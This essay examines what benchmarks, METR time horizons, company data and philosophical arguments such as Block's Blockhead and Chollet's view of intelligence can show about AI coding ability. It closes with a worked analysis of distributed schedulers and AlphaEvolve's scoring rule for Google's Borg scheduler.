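METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different unit, the time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and a model might finish a 10-hour task in 20 minutes.

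To find that point, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple version, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*), where *H* is the horizon, the task length at which the probability is one half, and *b* describes how steeply the probability falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's latest figures on 20 November. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, public models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

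Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, but a 50% success rate is far below what an employer needs. If *b* is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of just under 7 hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. These two figures illustrate the formula and are not measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

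Outside statisticians have found the trend in METR's time horizons more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for error in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than other skilled people, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Including failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks were harder than the successful attempts alone suggest. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

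Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to test how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, it hardly does, so a model that can manage 3-minute tasks needs little more ability to manage 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it is much harder. Some of the early growth in time horizons on METR's chart therefore required less improvement in ability than it seemed to. This doesn't explain growth among models that could already manage 30-minute tasks.

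The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble a job. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) wrote that most of its tasks stand alone and require no knowledge of an existing codebase, and that they tend to have clear goals and be less messy than real work. METR also noted that if a computer can grade a task, AI companies can train on similar ones, and they do so extensively. To avoid overestimating what models can do at work, an evaluator would have to invent checkable tasks that are more realistic than the ones companies use in training.

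### Work that no test can grade

Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR's employees considered none of them useful, though METR's own term is the milder "borderline-useful". In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

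Designing an evaluation is a demanding test, and most engineers would struggle with it too. But running an evaluation well is useful only if it is the right one, and designing the right one takes the same kind of judgment as deciding what to build. The Google team spent much of its year on the orchestrator deciding what to build.

Judgment matters for finished code as well. METR says in its guide to time horizons that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. Automatic tests check what a program does in the cases their author thought of, but maintainers also have to read the code and change it later. They could reasonably reject a patch that passes every test if it duplicates an existing function, leaves the documentation out of date or solves the problem in a way nobody else on the team would follow. A pass rate on hidden tests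 is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of an agent's patches that a team could merge unchanged.

### What AI companies see in their own work

AI companies have more reason than most to automate engineering, and some have begun to publish figures on their progress. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

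Figures that OpenAI published in November show that the intern's performance varies widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model for its users. That failure rate is among the most relevant figures for whether AI can replace engineers, because complex inference code is ordinary, difficult engineering. OpenAI published it even though the company would like AI to be able to do so.

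*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the company data to challenge forecasts that rely on METR's chart. Naam estimated time horizons from models' ECI scores and compared them with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from internal use, at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. An estimate for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes.

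Part of that difference probably comes from measurement. METR's testers usually meet a task cold, whereas an engineer who knows the code might finish the same work in a fraction of the time, so it would count as a shorter task inside a company. Naam also considers the objection that some tasks people give agents may be impossible. Benchmark tasks have known solutions, but a researcher may ask for a speed-up that doesn't exist. And Naam compared the company data with an extrapolation from benchmark scores rather than with METR's own measurements. Still, these effects would have to be large to account for a factor of 33, and it seems likely that agents really are much less reliable on companies' everyday work than on benchmarks.

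Anthropic has published less, but it gave METR access to internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research there. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, an index of benchmark results, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of this but had no decisive evidence, and its broader estimate of the speed-up was also very uncertain.

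Readers can't check the reasoning behind METR's assessment because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. The assessment is better evidence than a company's word alone, but it deserves less weight than a study with open data.

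Even if AI truly doubled research speed, that would be a finding about people who work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that also studied people working with AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is extra training for an existing model). METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants still put in hours of their own work, and because both groups had AI, the experiment measures the gain from a better model, not the gain over working unaided.

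### Freelance jobs and professional tasks

Freelance work suits this kind of test because a client has already described the job, paid for it and accepted a result. The Remote Labor Index has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. A commenter on the article by Hong and colleagues cited a best score of 2.5%, with GPT-5 on 1.7%. About 46% of the failures were below professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed. GPT-5 was released in 2025, so scores from its generation are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. They are useful for comparison, because GPT-5 scored 57% on the profile of mental abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

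Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, built a similar test from 322 jobs that people had completed to the client's satisfaction. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job and marked some as critical, and an agent failed the job if it missed any critical criterion. This is stricter than Epoch's average and closer to how clients behave. But the selection of jobs favours the agents, because every job was clear enough for a stranger to finish.

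Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, made a similar criticism of the Remote Labor Index and two other tests of professional work. They expected AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but argued that the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could automate an entire profession.

The research firm SemiAnalysis released a benchmark called GDPx in November 2026, with 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers in fields such as chip design, finance, law and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. When the benchmark launched less than four weeks earlier, the highest score was 12%. Safety filters that block some work in biology and cybersecurity lowered the leaders' scores, and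 two fields gave no partial credit by default. The 19.3% is also not the share of professional work that AI can do, because Kan and colleagues chose fields where they thought the strongest models would be most valuable and made the tasks very hard. They rated GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering despite its first place, much as Lee had found with its predecessor.

### Most of the tasks, but not the job

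Listing the tasks in a job is a sensible start, though a job is more than its tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Suppose AI did 90% of an engineer's work instantly and the last 10% took as long as before. The engineer could do ten times as much, but the company would still need an engineer. If the company didn't have ten times as much work to do, it might need far fewer engineers, so AI could eliminate most engineering jobs without being able to do all of any one engineer's job.

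The remaining tenth is hard to hand over partly because AI agents lack context. An engineer knows which customer depends on an odd feature, why the team abandoned last year's design and whom to ask before changing the billing system. Little of this is in the code. A company could solve some of the problem by writing more of it down, since agents can search documents quickly. But somebody has to notice that a fact is relevant before searching for it.

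Reliability is a separate problem, and OpenAI's figures help show how large it is. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time on a task that would take an engineer three hours, and otherwise produces nothing useful, it saves an average of 0.46 × 3 hours, or about 83 minutes. It is worth using if the engineer needs less than 83 minutes to write the request and check the answer. If nobody checks, more than half of the finished work will be wrong. An agent can therefore be useful as an assistant at a success rate far too low for it to replace an engineer.

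Checking also determines who is responsible for the result. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. This is partly a choice about control, which a more capable model would not automatically change, and partly a sensible response to errors like GPT-6 Astra's misread experiment. Whoever signs off on a system must be able to tell a discovery from a faulty setting, so an agent that confuses them can't yet take over that role.

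### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on change in people and organisations than on capabilities.

The way models are trained gives good reason to expect such a gap, because reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer. The results of choosing a research direction may take months to appear, and experts may disagree about whether the choice was good. Newsroom America quotes this explanation for METR's results and reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

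The main reply is that performance on open-ended tasks is rising too. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on their hard-to-score tasks, and Fable 5.2 scored its 82% on work that Epoch's staff graded by hand. Skill at checkable tasks probably carries over to some extent, since an agent that makes fewer coding mistakes is more likely to finish an open-ended project.

Both sides could be right, because the gap can widen while performance improves on both kinds of task. Researchers would need to measure both kinds on the same scale to tell whether it is widening, and they don't yet do so. A time horizon can double indefinitely, but a rubric score of 65% can't double even once, because it is capped at 100%. Naam made the closest thing to a direct comparison, and found that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.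 That supports Kapoor and colleagues, but it covers only four months at one company. There is much stronger evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing.

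## What can success on a known problem prove?

Scores and time horizons measure how much an AI system can do, but not how it does it. That distinction matters for a known problem because the system may pass by already having the answer. Philosophers debated this possibility long before language models existed, and their examples still help us judge an AI that rebuilds familiar software.

### A machine that only looks things up

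Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test. A very large team of programmers writes out every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the personality consistent, they write those replies as Block's Aunt Bertha might have. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It answers each later sentence the same way, choosing from the conversations that match everything typed so far.

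The machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system, so good behaviour alone can't establish intelligence.

Block's other example is closer to the engineering case. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but only by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are good, but they aren't evidence of Jones's own ability. Similarly, an AI that reproduces a published scheduler may only be copying a good design by engineers at Google. But Block thought that if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own.

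Some philosophers reject the argument. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar defends a version of the view that only the relation between a brain's inputs and outputs matters, and so accepts that Blockhead has a mind. This dispute matters less for assessing a coding agent than one might expect, because Pelczar's view concerns how a system would respond to every possible input, while a demonstration shows its response to only one.

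Millière and Buckner (2024) apply Block's worry to today's systems in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They compare a model that has seen the test questions to a student who found the answer key online. They also cite experiments in which neural networks reproduced the labels that researchers had randomly assigned to millions of examples. The labels followed no principle, so the networks must have memorised them. Millière and Buckner propose treating "it is only a Blockhead" as the default explanation and seeing whether the evidence can overturn it. They think it can, because models also blend patterns from their training data into new outputs.

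### How big would the table have to be?

Block considered an estimate that a table of every possible hour-long conversation would need 10^1500 entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe, and replied that the machine only had to be logically possible. That was enough to refute a definition of intelligence, which was Block's purpose, but it does not show that an actual AI system might be a Blockhead, because no data centre could hold such a table.

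*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) calculates how long a conversation must be to rule out a machine that takes its answers from a lookup table. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so even an enormous one covers only short exchanges. Shieber generously assumed that the universe can store 10^200 bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 670, and English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the limit is about 670 characters, or 140 words. A machine that gave sensible answers for more than a minute, on any subject the judge chose, could not be relying on a complete table.

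The same reasoning works without a human judge. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* argues that no finite set of answers can prove that a program is calculating a function rather than looking it up, but that the program's size can prove this, because a table must grow with the number of cases and a calculation doesn't. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a table with *m* entries of *b* bits each a score of log₂ *m* divided by *mb*, which shrinks towards zero as the table grows. A table of all 100-word conversations in a 10,000-word vocabulary would need 10^400 entries and would score about 10^-400.

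The number of possible cases also grows very quickly in software. Suppose a specification involves 40 independent yes-or-no choices, and each resulting program takes up 40 kilobytes. A customer might then want any of about 1.1 trillion different programs, which together would fill 44 petabytes. That is roughly 22,000 times the space taken up by a model with a trillion two-byte parameters. A model that could write any of these programs correctly would have to construct them from something much smaller than the full list.

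Some philosophers and computer scientists have drawn a stronger conclusion, which Scott Aaronson describes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). They argue that to explain how a compact, efficient program could pass the Turing test, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but declines to say whether it settles which programs have minds.

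I think the argument about size is convincing against the idea that language models are just lookup tables, but it helps much less with a single known problem. The table has to be enormous only because the judge can ask anything. If an engineer asks for the standard version of a standard system, one entry is enough, and the training data may well contain it many times.

Shieber discusses the "cooked demo", in which a judge asks only questions that the program can handle. The resulting transcript impresses outsiders but shows nothing about the program's general capacity. An engineer who asks for a familiar design can unintentionally produce the same kind of misleading result.

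The questioner can also give the answer away. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, as a cautionary tale. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and stopped when the questioner's posture changed, so he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. A prompt from someone who has spent a year on a problem may contain similar hints.

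Shieber's remedy is to ask many questions and choose them at random. A system that can handle less than half of the whole range of questions has only about a 1 in 500 chance of handling at least 75 of 100 drawn from that range. The programs people choose to show off online are nothing like a random sample of possible software.

Another remedy is to test the system on problems just outside the lookup table it may be using. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't supply 13 × 12. It argues that behavioural tests can make it highly implausible that a system relies on a lookup table, though they don't strictly prove how the system works inside.

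However, they can't rule out a mixture. Block suggested that a hybrid, with a relatively small store of conversations and a set of simple tricks, might do as well as most people in a Turing test. A coding model could likewise hold many common designs and some shallow rules for adjusting them. It would be compact and pass many tests, but it would fail when a requirement called for a different design.

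### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) gives a different reason for distrusting success on known tasks. He defines skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills across a range of tasks. This measure of intelligence also accounts for how much the tasks differ from what the system has met before. Developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data without making it any better at learning.

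Chollet illustrates this with a program that stores situations from a video game along with the right action in each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the action recorded for it. With unlimited data the program could master the game, yet its ability to generalise would not improve. OpenAI Five was a real case. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players at the video game Dota 2, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

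Chollet concludes that being good at a particular task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task itself consists of learning many different kinds of new skill. People find this counterintuitive because skill is good evidence of intelligence in a human. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and whoever can learn chess can probably learn many other things. But a chess program may have reached the same strength by a method that doesn't work for anything else.

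Chollet treats generalisation as a matter of degree. A program that works through every possible game of noughts and crosses doesn't generalise at all, because it has already covered every situation that could arise. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as writing a common kind of web form for another customer. Broad generalisation covers a whole field, including situations the developers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. A known problem in its usual form tests local generalisation at most.

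In a February 2024 post that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet put the point more bluntly: "Memorization works, as long as you don't need to adapt to novelty." He also described language models as a big curve fit to a very large dataset. That description was of early 2024 models, and better models could prove it wrong without affecting the argument that memorization can be enough for a known task. Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to test adaptation to novelty directly.

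Chollet's conclusion is about what *demonstrates* intelligence, but evidence can be useful even if it falls well short of a demonstration. How strong the evidence from success on a known task is depends on what a system could achieve on that task without reasoning.

### From copying to derivation

Recall and reasoning are the ends of a range, and a single program can draw on both. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives evaluators working definitions of memorization, comprehension and reasoning. Memorization is the near-exact reproduction of a token sequence the model has seen before, and it usually survives only small changes in wording. Comprehension relies on learned associations that still hold when the question is paraphrased. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which what the model has found so far determines what it tries next and when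 it stops.

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. A model asked for it can copy the textbook function verbatim, since there are thousands of copies on the web to draw on.

Adapting a template takes slightly more than reproducing it. When asked for the first event at or after nine o'clock, the model still halves the search range at each step but changes the comparison, so that the function returns a position even if no event happened at exactly nine. The model has to identify which line to change, though its training data probably contains many similar changes.

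Now suppose the log is spread over ten machines whose clocks may each be wrong by up to two seconds. Binary search, merging sorted lists and allowing for clock error are all well-known techniques, but the model has to combine them and meet two requirements that aren't part of the textbook function. It must start reading each log two seconds early, and it can't trust the merged order of events whose timestamps are less than four seconds apart.

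Finally, suppose the log is on magnetic tape, and winding the tape takes far longer than reading it. Halving may no longer be a good idea, because it sends the tape back and forth. A model that had not been trained on a method for this problem would have to derive one, using the winding and reading times to work out where to read next and checking that the result was faster than the alternatives.

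Recall, as defined earlier, covers copying and light adaptation. Combining known parts can be close to recall if they fit together unchanged, but it takes reasoning when the requirements change how they have to fit, as the faulty clocks do. The finished code often doesn't show whether it came from recall or reasoning. A student who has never seen binary search might work out the idea of halving and write the same ten lines as the textbook. Nwadike and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks, where final-answer accuracy doesn't show how a model reached its answers.

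Practice can also reduce how much reasoning a task requires. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may need real reasoning to solve the next problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could likewise reduce the reasoning a programming problem requires, even if that exact problem never appears in training.

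By Nwadike and colleagues' definition, an agent is reasoning while it debugs a recalled design. But the definition is generous. They also count looking for a file on a computer as a kind of search, so an agent that searched adaptively for a published solution and then copied it could count as reasoning too.

Sceptics can define recall too broadly. If it includes any recombination of anything people have written, however abstract, then no program a model writes could count as evidence of reasoning, and most human work would be recall too. The claim that a model is limited to recall is testable only if it predicts which tasks the model will fail.

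### Engineers reuse designs too

A human engineer who needs a scheduler will normally install an existing one or follow a published design. Most colleagues would worry if the engineer invented a new way for machines to agree on shared data when well-tested methods exist. We expect a competent person to reuse existing solutions, so it would be odd to hold that against an AI.

Millière and Buckner point to a tradition of philosophers, including David Hume, who thought that copying abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence, and even of creativity and rational decision-making, if the copying was flexible enough. If this is right, showing that an AI used patterns from its training data does not show that it lacks intelligence. We would also need to know how flexibly it can use them.

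This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reuse disproves intelligence, but it doesn't make reuse strong evidence for intelligence. Employers don't treat reuse as strong evidence of intelligence in people either. An interviewer who suspects that a candidate has memorised the answer to a programming question will change the question. Engineers who reuse a design are also expected to recognise when it no longer fits, and an interviewer can test this only by altering the requirements.

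The main difference between a person and a model here is memory. Few people could write out several thousand lines of working code without understanding them, so we can reasonably assume that an engineer who produces such a program knows how it works. That assumption is much riskier for a model, because its training data may contain many versions of the program.

### How much should a pass change anyone's mind?

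Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, makes this comparison exact. Suppose a system is either generally capable, meaning it can work out answers to many kinds of problems, or recall-bound, meaning it can only reproduce or lightly adapt what it has already seen. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose that before the test each kind is equally likely. On a known problem, the generally capable system passes with probability 0.95 and the recall-bound one with probability 0.80. If the system passes, the probability that it is generally capable becomes

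(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54.

The pass raises the probability that the system is generally capable from 50% to only 54%. A failure would have a larger effect, lowering it from 50% to 20%, because the generally capable system fails 5% of the time and the recall-bound one 20%, and 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) is 20%.

Suppose a generally capable system has a 70% chance of solving a new problem and a recall-bound system has a 5% chance. A pass then raises the probability that the system is generally capable from 50% to 93%, and a failure lowers it to 24%. The new problem is better evidence than the known one because the recall-bound system is so unlikely to solve it, even though the generally capable system is also less likely to pass.

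With these figures, a pass on a known problem multiplies the odds by about 1.2, and a pass on a new one multiplies them by 14. Outweighing one pass on a new problem would take 16 independent passes on known problems. In practice it would take more, because the passes are not independent. A model that has plenty of published code to recall for one popular system probably has plenty for other popular systems too.

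Demonstrations rarely settle arguments, partly because a pass on a known problem should change people's views so little. On these figures, a sceptic who starts at 10% should move to about 12% after a pass on the known problem, and an enthusiast who starts at 90% should move to about 91%. A pass on the new problem would take the sceptic to 61%.

The result depends heavily on how likely recall was to succeed. The table uses even starting odds and a pass rate of 0.95 for the generally capable system, and varies only the recall-bound system's pass rate.

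| Chance that a recall-bound system passes | Probability of general capability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| 0.20 | 83% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

Success on a known problem can therefore still be useful evidence. A system limited to recall might have only a 20% chance of writing a long program with an unusual combination of requirements, even if every technique in it is in a textbook. A pass would then be fairly strong evidence. Much of the disagreement over Dogan's orchestrator is about how likely such a system would be to succeed, which depends on how much of the design was already public and how much was in the prompt.

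The table also shows why this isn't a double standard between people and machines. The same rule applies to both, and only the chance of succeeding by recall differs. If someone without general engineering ability would have a 5% chance of producing a working scheduler from memory, an engineer's success raises the probability that they have that ability from 50% to 95%. The same program from a model with a large store of published schedulers might raise the probability for the model only to 54%.

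Failure is strong evidence only if a capable system would rarely fail. An ambiguous prompt, a broken test or a lost network connection can defeat any system. If such faults raised the generally capable system's failure rate from 5% to 15% and left the other system's rate at 20%, a failure would lower a 50% probability of general capability only to 43%. The log of a failed run is therefore worth reading before one draws conclusions from the failure.

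Published successes are even weaker evidence, because people are more likely to post about an impressive result than a dull one. If 20 engineers each gave a recall-bound system a known problem that it had an 80% chance of solving, at least one would almost certainly have a success to report. A reader who saw only that post would learn almost nothing about which kind of system it was.

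## What would a distributed scheduler written by an AI show?

How much a working scheduler shows depends on how easily an AI could have written it from memory, which varies between parts of the scheduler. The software has to choose a machine for each job, share resources fairly between users, choose which of its copies is in charge, and recover when a machine fails. Engineers published standard solutions to these problems long ago, but each solution leaves some decisions to the people who run the machines.

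### The parts of a scheduler

Choosing machines for jobs is a packing problem, because each machine has limited processors and memory. A common rule, best fit, puts each job on the machine where it will leave the least room, which keeps other machines free for large jobs. When jobs differ mainly in how long they take, the textbook rule, longest job first, is to go through the jobs from longest to shortest and give each to the machine with the least work. An engineer can't learn from either rule whether a company's machines run out of memory before they run out of processors, or how far to trust users' estimates of how long their jobs will take.

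Dominant resource fairness, which researchers at Berkeley published in 2011, is a standard method for fair sharing. A user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest share of, and the scheduler next serves the user whose share of their dominant resource is smallest. In the researchers' example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. One user's tasks need 1 processor and 4 GB each, and another's need 3 processors and 1 GB each. The method runs three tasks for the first user and two for the second, so the first holds two-thirds of the memory and the second holds two-thirds of the processors. Someone still has to decide whether the payroll team should get a double share at the end of the month, or whether an urgent job may interrupt one that has been running for six hours.

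A scheduler usually runs as several copies so that it keeps working if one fails. If two copies started jobs independently, they could start the same job twice, so the copies use a consensus protocol, such as Paxos or Raft, to agree on a leader. In Raft, as *A Domain Specific Language for Testing Consensus Implementations* (2023) explains, a candidate asks the other copies for votes and becomes leader once a majority accepts. Any two majorities share at least one copy, and each copy votes only once per election, so two candidates can't both win. The leader then adds each request to a log, and the request counts as committed once a majority of the copies have added it to their logs. Engineers choose how long the copies wait before they assume that the leader has failed. If the wait is too short, a brief network delay sets off a needless election. If it is too long, no new jobs start for a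 while after a real crash.

To recover from failures, the scheduler checks for regular signals from every machine and restarts the jobs of any machine that stops sending them. Long jobs save their progress so they don't have to start over. John Young's 1974 approximation puts the best interval between saves at about √(2*CM*), where *C* is the time a save takes and *M* is the average time between failures. If a save takes 2 minutes and a machine fails every 10,000 minutes (about once a week), the job should save every 200 minutes. A model can easily recall the formula, but *C* and *M* must be measured. Some jobs are also unsafe to restart. A machine that stops sending signals may only have lost its connection, and if its job was charging customers' cards, a second copy could charge them again.

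An AI could therefore assemble a respectable scheduler almost entirely from published material. Decisions that depend on the workload are better evidence of reasoning, unless the prompt already specified them, as it may have for Dogan's orchestrator.

### Five jobs on two machines

Suppose two machines receive jobs of length 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The longest-job-first rule assigns a 3 to each machine, then a 2 to each, and then the last 2 to either. One machine finishes at time 5 and the other at 7. A better plan puts both long jobs on one machine and the three short ones on the other, so both finish at 6. No plan can beat that, because there are 12 units of work for two machines.

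The mathematician Ronald Graham proved in 1969 that on two machines, scheduling the longest job first never takes more than 7/6 as long as the best plan, and these five jobs are a classic example that reaches that limit exactly. A model could have learned both the rule and this case where it fails from its training data.

If switching a machine from a length-3 job to a length-2 job adds a delay of 2, the machine that runs 3, 2, 2 finishes at 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9. The plan that keeps the two lengths on separate machines has no switches, so it still finishes at 6. Because the delay applies in only one direction, running the short jobs first would bring the textbook assignment back to 7, but finishing at 6 requires a different assignment.

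The changed task is better evidence about the system that solves it because the familiar rule now does much worse, taking 50% longer than necessary. A system that works from the requirements can recognize that switching takes a lot of time and group the jobs by length. But the best plan is the same with and without the delay, so a model could still pass by recalling the answer to the classic example, without accounting for the delay.

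As a second change, suppose a machine needs the delay of 2 between consecutive long jobs, perhaps to cool down. The plan that was best before now finishes at 8, and the textbook assignment, which finishes at 7, is the best possible.

| Plan | No delay | Delay from a long job to a short one | Delay between two long jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest job first (3, 2, 2 and 3, 2) | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Lengths kept apart (3, 3 and 2, 2, 2) | 6 | 6 | 8 |

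Neither plan is best in every column, so a scheduler has to adjust its plan to the delay. With five jobs and two machines there are only 32 possible assignments, and an agent could write a short program to try them all. With 100 jobs there are about 10^30, too many to try, so the scheduler needs a good rule for its workload.

### AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that looks for such rules by trial and selection. Engineers supply a program and an automatic way to score it. Two Gemini models propose changes to the code, a fast one for a wide range of ideas and a more powerful one for depth. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, stores it in a database, and chooses versions from that database to show the models in the next round.

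Google applied AlphaEvolve to the function that its scheduler, Borg, uses to rank machines for a waiting job. Borg first rules out the machines that can't run the job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but couldn't put a job where it doesn't fit. AlphaEvolve started from the existing function and scored each candidate replacement in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Engineers tested the best candidate on recent data that the search had not used, found that it beat the existing function, and installed it across Google's data centres. By May 2025 it had been in production for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

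The recovered capacity had been stranded. A machine with no free memory can't accept another job even if half its processors are idle. The new function is only a few lines long. If a job would take a fraction *c* of a machine's free processors and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*).

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, so the score is higher when the job would use the same fraction of a machine's free processors and free memory. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB, a machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 64 GB free scores about −4.9, because the job would leave it with 56 GB but only 2 processors. The first two terms raise the score of machines with more free resources, so one with 20 processors and 80 GB free scores −2.2, whereas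 best fit would have chosen the fullest machine.

Both ideas were already public. Kubernetes has long had scoring rules that favour machines with more free resources and machines whose processor and memory use would be balanced. The model could have recalled both ideas, but no publication could have shown that this combination would beat Google's existing function on Google's own jobs. AlphaEvolve found that out from the simulator. It changed only a small part of the scheduler and left fair sharing, the choice of leader and recovery as they were.

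Later projects have extended the approach. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists an agent that decides, within a memory budget, whether to run AI tools on ordinary processors or graphics chips (GPUs). In *Autopoiesis* (2026), a language model keeps revising the scheduling policy of a cluster that serves AI models, as conditions change.

### Berkeley's experiments

In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), Cheng, Liu and colleagues tried this kind of search on 11 computer systems problems, mainly with OpenEvolve, an open-source program based on AlphaEvolve's main ideas. Each search took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost no more than about $20.

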